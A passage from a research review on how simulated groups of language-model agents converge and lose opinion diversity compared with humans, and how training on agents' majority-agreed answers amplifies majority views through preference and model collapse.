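which are the disagreement among people with the same profile $p$ and the differences between the averages for different profiles. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. A model then gives the likeliest answer every time, which eliminates all disagreement within a profile. If 60% of philosophers with some profile accept a view, all of their simulated counterparts accept it. That alone would lower the variance and inflate the correlations, even in a model that knew the true percentages. It is still a real loss for a developer who generates data this way. The comparison has another weakness, which is that the philosophers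 answered only 19% of the questions while the models answered 36% to 70%.

Adding detail to personas doesn't make them as diverse as people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, nationality, politics and hobbies. Eight models, mostly with 4 to 32 billion parameters, used these personas to answer a 44-item personality questionnaire that 2,058 Americans had also answered. The researchers measured coverage as the share of human respondents whose answers were close to those of at least one persona. The best model, Qwen3 4B, covered 80%, and the worst covered 6%. But even Qwen's personas varied along only about half as many independent dimensions as the humans did. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped.

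In the same study, the models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them. In every such model, personas with a "high" level of a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those with a "low" level, and in Qwen3 32B the gap was nearly 14. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, where two standard deviations would be huge. It would be fairer to compare the personas with people grouped by their own trait scores. If those scores follow a normal curve, the average of the top third is about four within-group standard deviations above that of the bottom third. The models still exaggerate, but less than the paper suggests.

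The study's moral questions are closer to alignment. The personas rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. Qwen3 4B's personas gave an effective number of only 1.2 answers per scenario, and all 1,144 of them agreed on 17 scenarios. The figure was 4.3 for a Llama model that its developers had fine-tuned to play literary characters. But the personas' politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings, and conservative and liberal personas differed hardly more than two randomly chosen groups. The study had no human comparison for these scenarios, so the right figure is unknown, although it would be surprising if politics mattered so little to people's moral judgments.

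### Similar answers without any persona

Personas start from what a model tends to write by default, and different models have similar defaults. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests adapted from real users' messages, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and sampled 50 responses to each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between one model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. This overlap could explain why Xu and colleagues gained so little from mixing backbones.

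The size of the effect is in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study used responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these are bound to be less similar. Among answers to the same request that express different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are still more similar under this fairer comparison. Neither paper includes human answers to the same requests, so neither shows how much more alike models are than people.

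Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which responses about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In responses that the original researchers shared, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used a long tail of rarer metaphors. The long tail matters for simulated societies because a view that a model rarely produces is easier to recover than one it never produces. Changing the prompt increased the variety of responses.

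### What exposure to other agents removes

Xu and colleagues then had each of their five agents answer every question again after seeing the other four agents' answers, which the prompt said it could take into account. One round of this reduced diversity by an average of 1.27 points, and every group tested lost some. Over five rounds, some groups held steady and others lost more, but none returned to its starting level. The agents' answers moved slightly closer to those of their own countries, so a test of individual accuracy would have shown an improvement.

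The average starting gap across the 18 models was 15.3 points, about twelve times this loss. On this evidence, most of the missing diversity was absent before the agents interacted. But these agents exchanged only answers, with no arguments and no instruction to agree. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' agents did exchange written statements, and the effect of discussion varied widely between models. The split between diversity missing at the start and diversity lost through interaction is not fixed, so a developer has to measure both for each set-up.

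A case study on public budgets suggests why the starting diversity matters. Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to run agents representing the most diverse and the least diverse sets of five countries from their earlier search. Each agent chose four of 13 public projects, such as green energy, security cameras or support for immigrants, and repeated the vote 20 times. The less diverse group concentrated its 400 votes on a few projects, while the more diverse group spread its votes much more widely. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. However, the two groups represented different countries, and people in five similar countries might also want similar projects. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

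### Ideas and meaning in open-ended exchange

Two studies from 2026 let agents write freely and measured the variety of ideas or meanings in the text. They did not measure the variety of moral positions, and agents can write about dozens of subjects while holding the same values.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting. Its main measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different ideas a set of texts contains. In 87% of comparisons, the score matched experts' judgments of which set was more diverse. Groups of junior-researcher personas without a leader scored 8.08, while teams of expert personas from different fields scored 4.65. The expert personas' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

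Seniority alone doesn't explain the result, because senior personas were more diverse than junior ones when everyone spoke as equals. The paper attributes the result to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, and concludes that the structure of interaction matters more than any weakness in the models. The comparison shows that structure matters, but it can't rule out that the models contributed, since the models used in every structure had shared tendencies of their own.

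Larger groups added few ideas. The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Within a single discussion, however, the range of ideas widened slightly over the rounds, even as the group settled on a general direction. A developer who reads one transcript may therefore see lively exploration, and notice how similar the discussions are only after reading many of them.

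Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran much longer conversations, in which three agents talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. They ran this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and measured the distance in meaning between each block of ten rounds and the first block. The agents kept using new words, but the distance soon levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. In a separate comparison, Reddit discussions covered a wider range of meanings than agent conversations matched by topic and length.

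A constant distance from the start is weak evidence of narrowing, because a conversation can keep moving to new topics while staying equally far from where it began. Kong and colleagues therefore also measured the variety of meanings within blocks of text. This variety fell between the early and late parts of the conversations, but only by 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

They tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds:

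- **Settings and prompts:** temperature, response length, a decoding method that avoids repetition, removal of memory, more varied retrieval of memories, and different prompts or personas.
- **Models and training:** mixed models, models with weaker safety training, suppression of sycophancy inside the model, and reinforcement learning that rewards diversity.
- **Organisation:** the number of agents, other software for running them, and random text inserted every 30 rounds.

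None of the interventions reliably restored a wider range of coherent meaning. Reinforcement learning made separate conversations more different from one another, but only because each filled with different nonsense. With three runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and each intervention was only one version of a broader technique. The failures show that no easy setting fixes the problem, but they don't rule out a fix.

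### Where the sameness comes from

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share defaults because their training data overlaps or includes text that other models wrote, but companies keep the relevant details secret. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, meaning one that has learned only to continue text. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the subjects they would test. After fine-tuning, the model had a favourite metaphor for time and for three of the other four subjects, and it can't have learned these favourites from the fine-tuning examples.

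Adding one example of the model's favourite metaphor for a subject raised its use to between 48% and 92%. Adding one unlikely metaphor, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens this claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it. How often a metaphor appeared in the pretraining text didn't predict the favourites by itself, so shared data can't explain them through frequency alone.

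Much of the diversity lost in training disappears before preference training, which is often blamed for the loss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's outputs at each stage of training. In the version that learned to reason from two other models' answers, imitating those answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, and preference training removed another 4%. In a version trained on more varied examples, the losses were 38% and 23%. Both versions ended with about a third of the original diversity. A version trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93%. The source of the examples therefore seems to matter as well as the training method, but the comparison is less clean because the version with more varied examples started from the reasoning model, which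 had already lost diversity.

The reasoning model's loss of diversity in meaning reached 78% on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions of value. Yet its answers to the same prompt tended to contradict one another, according to a program that detects contradictions. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was merely inconsistent, so the 78% figure doesn't measure the share of moral positions lost.

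Preference training can still narrow opinions. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was a real philosopher's view and the rejected answer was its opposite. Although the philosophers disagreed with each other, the entropy of their simulated answers fell by 8.6%, and the simulated philosophers became unanimous on 15 questions. However, the relationships between answers to different questions became more realistic. Reward models, which score answers during training, may also push opinions towards one view. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments per item and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well where tastes differed.

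Shared context is the best explanation for the loss of diversity during a conversation, because each agent reads the others' words before writing. Kong and colleagues saw common words persist over 200 rounds while rare ones disappeared. In Llama 3 8B, some of the components that strengthened during the conversation find earlier sequences and promote their repetition. A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in the same way, so the process doesn't require agents to persuade one another. But models moved in different directions on a scale from individualism to collectivism, with text from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna agents becoming more collectivist and text from Phi-4 agents more individualist.

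Sampling, the partly random choice of each word, explains less of the similarity between responses than one might expect. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 under a sampling method designed to increase variety. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold, but its responses covered a narrower range of meaning. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) examines a related problem, the tendency of models to portray members of some social groups as more alike than members of others. Differences in the randomness of word choice did not account for this tendency in six models.

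Random variation between runs can also look like diversity between personas. Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, produced the most varied introductions of any model, but only 17% of the variation in language came from differences between personas. The rest came from differences between one persona's own attempts, so a developer who ran the same persona again would have got a different character.

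## How simulated groups compare with human groups

People's opinions can also converge when they talk, so several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare how far agents and people converge when discussing the same question, and which opinions they end up with. Some of these studies give each agent the opinion a real participant held before a recorded discussion.

### What discussion does to people's opinions

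*The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025) provides a human benchmark for moral questions. In the study, 200 people in groups of four discussed ten dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Participants rated the proposed action privately, agreed on a group rating, and then rated it privately again. The average variance of the private ratings fell from 5.92 to 3.42. This is a drop of about a quarter in standard deviation, so most of the private disagreement remained after the groups had agreed on a rating.

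Social influence also narrows people's estimates of facts and can make the crowd less accurate, as Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues found in 2011. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people move towards the most common values, so a biased crowd's estimates bunch more tightly around a wrong answer. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence harmed accuracy depended on the starting estimates as well as the structure of the network. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) used people's revisions of factual answers to build a model in which opinions could either converge or split over repeated interactions.

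In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public before and after giving them balanced information and holding moderated discussions. Participants do not have to reach agreement. One such panel considered in 2017 whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session. The change was also small in America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 American voters. Wali and Tayyab (2026) calculate in *Before You Poll with LLMs* that hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Larger individual changes can cancel out in averages like these.

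Measures of spread can miss group polarization. If the ratings of four like-minded people shift from 2, 3, 3 and 4 to 1, 2, 2 and 3, the standard deviation stays the same. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* therefore identifies groups whose members all start on the same side of an eight-point scale, and measures how far each private rating moves towards the nearer end. Comparisons between agents and people have mostly measured spread or the size of the majority.

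### Discussions between digital twins

The largest of these comparisons is *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Its lead researcher had earlier studied the drift of GPT-3.5 agents towards scientific consensus. After removing incomplete and invalid sessions, the researchers had data from 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements on which Americans disagree, such as "Angels are real" and "Euthanasia can be justified".

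Participants first privately rated how much they agreed with a statement, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave a reason. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post, then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. At the end, they privately rated their agreement again. Everyone met everyone else exactly once, so the researchers knew what each person had seen before writing each message.

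They could then replace every participant with a "digital twin", an agent given that person's demographic details, first rating, reason and first post. In the easier of two tests, a twin continues the real human conversation. In the main test, four twins hold the rest of the discussion among themselves, so any unrealistic message affects what follows.

The benchmark compares twins with people at the level of single messages, individuals and whole groups. It measures how far a twin's stated opinion is from the real person's, how far its change of opinion is from the real change, and how much the group converges. For group $g$, convergence is

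$$\Delta SD_g = SD(\text{final opinions}) - SD(\text{first opinions}),$$

which is negative when opinions move together. The private opinions are the participants' own ratings, while GPT-5 mini scored the stance of the public posts.

The table gives the average change for groups kept out of training, before and after the researchers fine-tuned the models on human messages.

| Group | Public, before | Public, after | Private, before | Private, after |
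|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.085 | – | −0.096 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.179 | −0.106 | −0.345 | −0.062 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.326 | −0.145 | −0.579 | −0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.348 | −0.118 | −0.476 | −0.222 |

People hardly converged at all. Before fine-tuning, the twins converged in private about four to six times as much as people did. This result held for all three models on a separate set of 32 topics, and in a sample of 20 groups that people scored. The evidence on public posts is weaker, at least for Llama, whose difference from people is smaller than the reported standard errors. On the 32 topics, Llama's posts converged slightly less than people's did.

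Chuang and colleagues link the excess to twins reacting too strongly to their partners. When they fitted DeGroot's averaging rule to the human discussions, a partner's opinion received a weight of only 14% in public posts and 8% in private opinions. Even with these small weights, the rule made public posts converge far more than people's did (−0.37), probably because averaging can only pull opinions together, while people also change their minds in ways unrelated to their partner's opinion.

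The untrained twins also abandoned extreme positions more readily. One participant thought mainstream news was biased and untrustworthy, and still thought so in the last round. The participant's Llama twin started at the same rating of 1, wrote of "a change of heart" and finished at 6. After fine-tuning, the twin finished at 1.

### What fine-tuning improved

Training the models to predict what participants wrote next brought average convergence much closer to the human level, and the Llama and Qwen twins converged slightly less in private than people did. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar topics, where people's private spread fell by 0.081 and the fine-tuned models' fell by between 0.116 and 0.298.

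The averages also look better than the individual predictions. Llama's error in predicting how a person's private opinion would change fell from 1.73 points to 0.90, which is still large on a six-point scale. Its average error in predicting a group's private convergence fell from 0.80 to 0.56, which is still several times the average human convergence. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the spread among four people can change a lot when one of them changes their opinion. Still, a developer who used these twins would get roughly the right amount of disagreement overall but often the wrong amount on a particular question. Errors also remained larger when twins produced the whole discussion than when they continued a human one.

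### Agreement on a reasoning puzzle

Unlike opinion questions, the Wason selection task can show whether agents agree because they have found the right answer. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, but most people get it wrong at first.

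*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, September 2026) replayed 100 recorded human discussions of this puzzle. Each agent started with one participant's first answer, was told to defend it, and was reminded of it on every turn. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash in either chat or reasoning mode.

The share of human groups that reached full consensus depends on the scoring method. It is 24% when everyone's last recorded choice counts, including those of the roughly one-fifth of participants who never posted a message, and 52% when only submitted answers count. The agents could also pass, but almost none stayed silent throughout, so the first method overstates the difference between agents and people.

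A fairer comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person posted. Of these, 51.1% reached consensus, compared with 85.2% of their simulated counterparts in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The gaps are 34.1 and 44.4 percentage points, close to the 34.0 and 43.9 found in the comparison based on submitted answers. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, and with 45 groups the gaps could plausibly be 15 points larger or smaller. Still, the two corrections produce almost the same gaps, and the comparison planned in advance produces larger ones, of 62 and 72 points.

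The next table separates correct from incorrect agreement. The human figures use the strictest scoring, which gives 24%. The reworded puzzle keeps the same logic but replaces the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle.

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% |
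| Chat mode, reworded | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded | 24.7% | 74.0% |

The reasoning agents' near-unanimity on the familiar puzzle looks like competence. On the reworded puzzle, they agreed slightly more often but were usually wrong. The new words may have contributed, since an agent might group maple and birch because both are trees. Even so, a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would be misled, because the consensus rate does not show whether the agents were right.

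Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents unable to see one another's messages. In chat mode, consensus fell from 87% to 31%, and wrong consensus from 32% to about 5%, so discussion had produced most of the agreement and had spread errors as well as correct answers. In reasoning mode, consensus fell only from 100% to 91%, so agents running the same model had agreed mainly because each could solve the puzzle alone.

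Telling Shao's chat agents to stay faithful to their assigned answer lowered consensus from 98.7% to 81.7%, but repeating that answer on every turn did not lower it further. When DEBATE removed the first opinion and post from the memory of its GPT-4o mini twins, private convergence nearly doubled. These results are compatible because all of Shao's agents knew their starting answer, and losing a starting position may affect convergence much more than being reminded of it.

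### Replaying deliberative polls

Agents' opinions may also move in a direction that people's don't. Jang and colleagues tested this with the Shin-Kori poll, using 498 agents based on real survey respondents. These respondents matched the panel in opinion, sex and age. The agents read short summaries of both sides, then talked in groups of six for three rounds. The study used six models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

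The real panel's support for resuming construction barely changed during its deliberative session. Simulated support moved by up to 18 points and ended between 31% and 49%, so every simulation reversed the panel's verdict. All six models gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly, so the reversal wasn't due to missing information. Renaming the plant also made little difference to the results.

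Most of the change in opinion didn't require other agents. When each agent saw only its own earlier messages, the final results were within 9 points of those from discussion. In a separate test, an argument persuaded fewer agents when the researchers attributed it to a fellow participant than when they gave no source. When they presented it as something the agent had said earlier, 81% to 93% switched sides. These agents don't show the excessive deference to partners seen in DEBATE, but they behave no more like people.

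In discussions of Korean policy, GPT-6 Sol agents gave reasons and responded to one another more as the rounds went on. But groups in which no agent changed sides scored as well as the others on nearly every measure of discussion quality, so a thoughtful transcript isn't evidence that the discussion affected any agent's opinion.

Wali and Tayyab made a similar comparison with America in One Room, giving agents the participants' demographic details and balanced briefings. In most of their tests the agents read but didn't talk. The change in hostility towards the other party varied greatly:

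| Participants | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab attribute these failures to agents following the model's stereotype of a partisan instead of following the briefing. One of their controls also suggests that some of the agents' apparent response to political arguments may be a response to having any text before the question. When articles about pasta, gardening and chess replaced the briefing, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini agents, over three times the human change.

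Adding other agents' responses didn't solve the problem. It reduced GPT-5.1's rise in hostility to 0.17 but increased Gemini's fall from 6.5 to 18 times the human figure. Both replays are also uneven comparisons, since the real participants had moderators, experts to question and much more time.

### Moral questions, longer discussions and newer models

DEBATE replays some human discussion of moral topics, including euthanasia and abortion, but its main results pool these with claims about astrology, taxes and the news. In a much smaller experiment by Shao, agents converged less than people in some versions of the simulation. Twenty students in Japan discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those with and without experience of job hunting started with clearly different opinions, and by the end had closed about three quarters of the gap. In the two versions without repeated reminders, agents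 closed only about a third as much of the gap as the students did. With five groups and one simulation per version, the experiment is far too small to weigh against DEBATE, but it is a reason not to assume that agents always converge more than people.

Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups of language-model agents with published findings on human groups, which become more willing than individuals to accept harming one person to save many. All six of their models shifted the same way when the harm was direct and personal, though not when it was indirect. The resemblance may be superficial, because a study of human groups traced their shift to greater concern for consequences, while the reasons for the shift seemed to differ between models. Llama 3.3 groups, for instance, also became more favourable to some actions with worse outcomes. The explanations for the models' shifts are less certain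 than the shifts themselves, because the signs of some reported estimates don't match the paper's description of them.

Groups can also differ in what they agree on. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents played a game in which they had to develop shared descriptions. Groups with few agents settled on concrete descriptions based on real-world analogies. Groups with many agents also reached strong consensus, but on more abstract descriptions that conveyed less information. A moral discussion with many agents could likewise end in a principle that everyone accepts but that gives less guidance on actual cases than one people would reach on their own.

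None of these replays compares a long human deliberation with a simulated one of similar length. DEBATE sessions last under half an hour, and the Shin-Kori agents had three rounds to represent three days of deliberation. The GPT-6 results show that the mismatch between simulated and human groups persists in newer models, but Jang and colleagues ran their agents with reasoning switched off. On the Wason task, switching reasoning on made agents agree more often and keep their assigned answers less often.

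## What training on agreed answers teaches a model

A developer who trains a model on a group's agreed answers treats agreement as a sign that the answers are good. Whether agreement is a reliable sign depends on why the agents agree. On the reworded Wason puzzle, for example, groups of agents agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer. Training can also turn a modest majority among the agents into near-certainty in the model.

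### When agreement is evidence

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question that has a correct answer. Each is right with probability $p$, and their judgments are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

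If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, in a group of 25 about 85%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If $p$ is below one half, larger groups do worse. With $p = 0.4$, the majority in a group of 25 is right 15% of the time.

The argument needs independence because errors cancel out only if people make different ones. Agents with the same backbone model are likely to share many mistakes, and discussion makes their answers more alike still. Effective sample size measures how much this matters. If every judgment $x_i$ has variance $v$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $v[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$. That equals the variance of an average of

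$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judgments. A hundred agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about two. Adding more hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$, so a million such agents would also count as two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents count as only nine.

These correlations are illustrative, and the formula is exact for averages but only a guide for majorities. Suppose each agent adopts one shared answer 71% of the time and otherwise answers independently, and every answer has a 60% chance of being right. The correlation between any two agents' results is then about 0.5. Nearly 90% of the agents are right when the shared answer is right, and fewer than 20% are right when it is wrong. The majority almost always follows the shared answer, so the majority of 101 agents is right 60% of the time, the same as a single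 agent.

Samanta and colleagues cite Condorcet when they argue that majority reasoning can serve as an anchor "when truth is ambiguous". His theorem supports a majority vote on the mathematics problems they tested, provided the agents are right more often than not and their errors are reasonably independent. But it doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer, because agents then have no probability $p$ of being right. If 25 agents agree about euthanasia, they may only be repeating what their backbone model tends to write.

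### How a majority label amplifies a view

Now let $p$ be the share of a population that favours an answer, instead of the chance of being right. The formula is the same, so majority voting, which makes a good jury more accurate, also makes a divided population look less divided. Suppose 60% of agents prefer answer A, which allows euthanasia under safeguards, and 40% prefer answer B, which rejects it. A developer who asks one random agent for each label gets A 60% of the time. With the same agents, taking the majority of five for each label gives A 68% of the time, and taking the majority of 25 gives A about 85% of the time.

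Preference training can widen the gap further. Most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

If 60% of the labels favour A, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With labels from majorities of 25, it is 1.71.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Samanta and colleagues used in one version of their method, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a pair in which A is the preferred answer, the loss is

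$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before training, and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger departures from that copy. If a share $q$ of the pairs prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the $\sigma$ term equals $q$, which gives

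$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table applies this to a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer. It shows how often the model gives A at the end, if training reaches the lowest possible loss.

| Source of each label | Labels favouring A | A after training, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
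|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Majority of 5 | 68% | 68% | 82% | 99.95% |
| Majority of 25 | 85% | 85% | 97% | Over 99.99% |

Real training usually stops before it reaches this point, so the figures show which way training pushes the model, not where it is likely to end up. But they also assume that the developer repeats the discussion many times for each question. With only one majority vote per question, every pair favours the same answer. Then $q = 1$ and the loss has no minimum, so it keeps falling as the probability of the minority answer approaches zero.

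### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and the trained model only maximises reward, it will give that answer every time. Developers therefore add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, the optimal model has the same form as the DPO equation above.

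The penalty doesn't ensure that the trained model matches people's preferences, even if the reward model represents them perfectly, because the result also depends on how often the original model gave each answer. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and 60% of people prefer A, but the original model gives A only 10% of the time. After training, it gives A only 14% of the time, so a strong bias in the original model can outweigh even a majority preference.

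In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt and found that the original model often assigned a vastly higher probability to one than to the other. This gap may be a poor measure of how often the model expresses each opinion, because an answer's probability is a product over all its words, which shrinks rapidly with length, and the same view can be worded in many ways. For example, a model might give one particular defence of euthanasia a tiny probability and still defend euthanasia often.

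They also replaced the usual penalty with one designed to make the model's preferences match the reward model's, which reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. But matching the reward model doesn't undo the effect of majority voting on the labels. If 60% of the original population chooses A and each label is the majority of 25 votes, a perfectly matched model gives A 85% of the time, and no one can recover the original 60% without knowing how the developer made the labels.

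### Minorities hidden in pooled preferences

Even if a developer keeps every individual judgment, pooling them can hide a minority's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that influences a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. A common example is the identity of the judge. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, even though this seriously harms the students who need the money and is only a small convenience for the rest.

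A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose that including information about the grant wastes the time of 80% of users, a loss of one point each, and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 points each. The average net benefit is 3.2 points per user, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives on average:

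$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Pooling does work if the disagreement is only noise that affects every answer in the same way, as when judges are careless or tired. Giving extra weight to strong preferences isn't a safe general solution either, because it could hand control to the most extreme members of a group.

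With simulated agents, the persona behind each judgment is hidden context unless the developer records it. In a group of five agents, a disability-rights campaigner might consider a safeguard essential while the other four consider it a minor inconvenience. In pooled comparisons, her objection would look the same as one agent's mild dislike of the wording.

### Fewer concepts after preference training

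*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) adds to the evidence from Olmo 3 that preference training narrows the range of a model's responses. The study compared pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one with preference training and one without, and used each model to simulate 150 people. Each simulated person was asked twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. If two answers from one person differ as much as answers from different people, the population is in effect one person who answers inconsistently.

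Real people scored 15.82 on a measure of differences between individuals, and every model scored well below that. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, only 3% of the human score, although the models had less diversity to lose. In a second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Preference training reduced the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing by 0.08. For real people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The models didn't show this extra diversity about politicians. Murthy and colleagues suggest this may be because political topics are a target of alignment.

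Neither task concerned moral values, and the Gemma models were an exception to the overall pattern. The evidence is still relevant to simulated consensus because four of the five models with preference training had learned from AI feedback. The fifth had learned from human feedback, but its untrained counterpart gave too many invalid answers for a comparison.

### When each model trains the next

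A trained model may later be used to run the agents whose answers become training data for its successor. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose information about the original data, which they call model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and eventually most of the variety can be lost.

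The simplest cause of lost diversity is sampling. If 1% of a model's answers express some view, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none that do. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the view from it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in simple statistical models, the variance eventually falls to zero. They also repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model, each time on text from the previous generation. Later generations became worse at predicting real encyclopedia articles, but the decline was minor when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data.

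Majority labels remove views much faster than random sampling does. For two views with shares $p$ and $1-p$, randomly sampling 100 answers per generation reduces the product $p(1-p)$ by an average of 1%, so it takes about 69 generations to halve. If instead every label comes from a majority of five and each new model reproduces its labels exactly, a view with 60% support rises to 68%, 81%, 95% and 99.9% in four generations. Samanta and colleagues describe repeated rounds of their method as a positive feedback loop, which is useful when the majority tends to be right. On a contested question, the same loop would nearly eliminate a 40% minority within a few generations.

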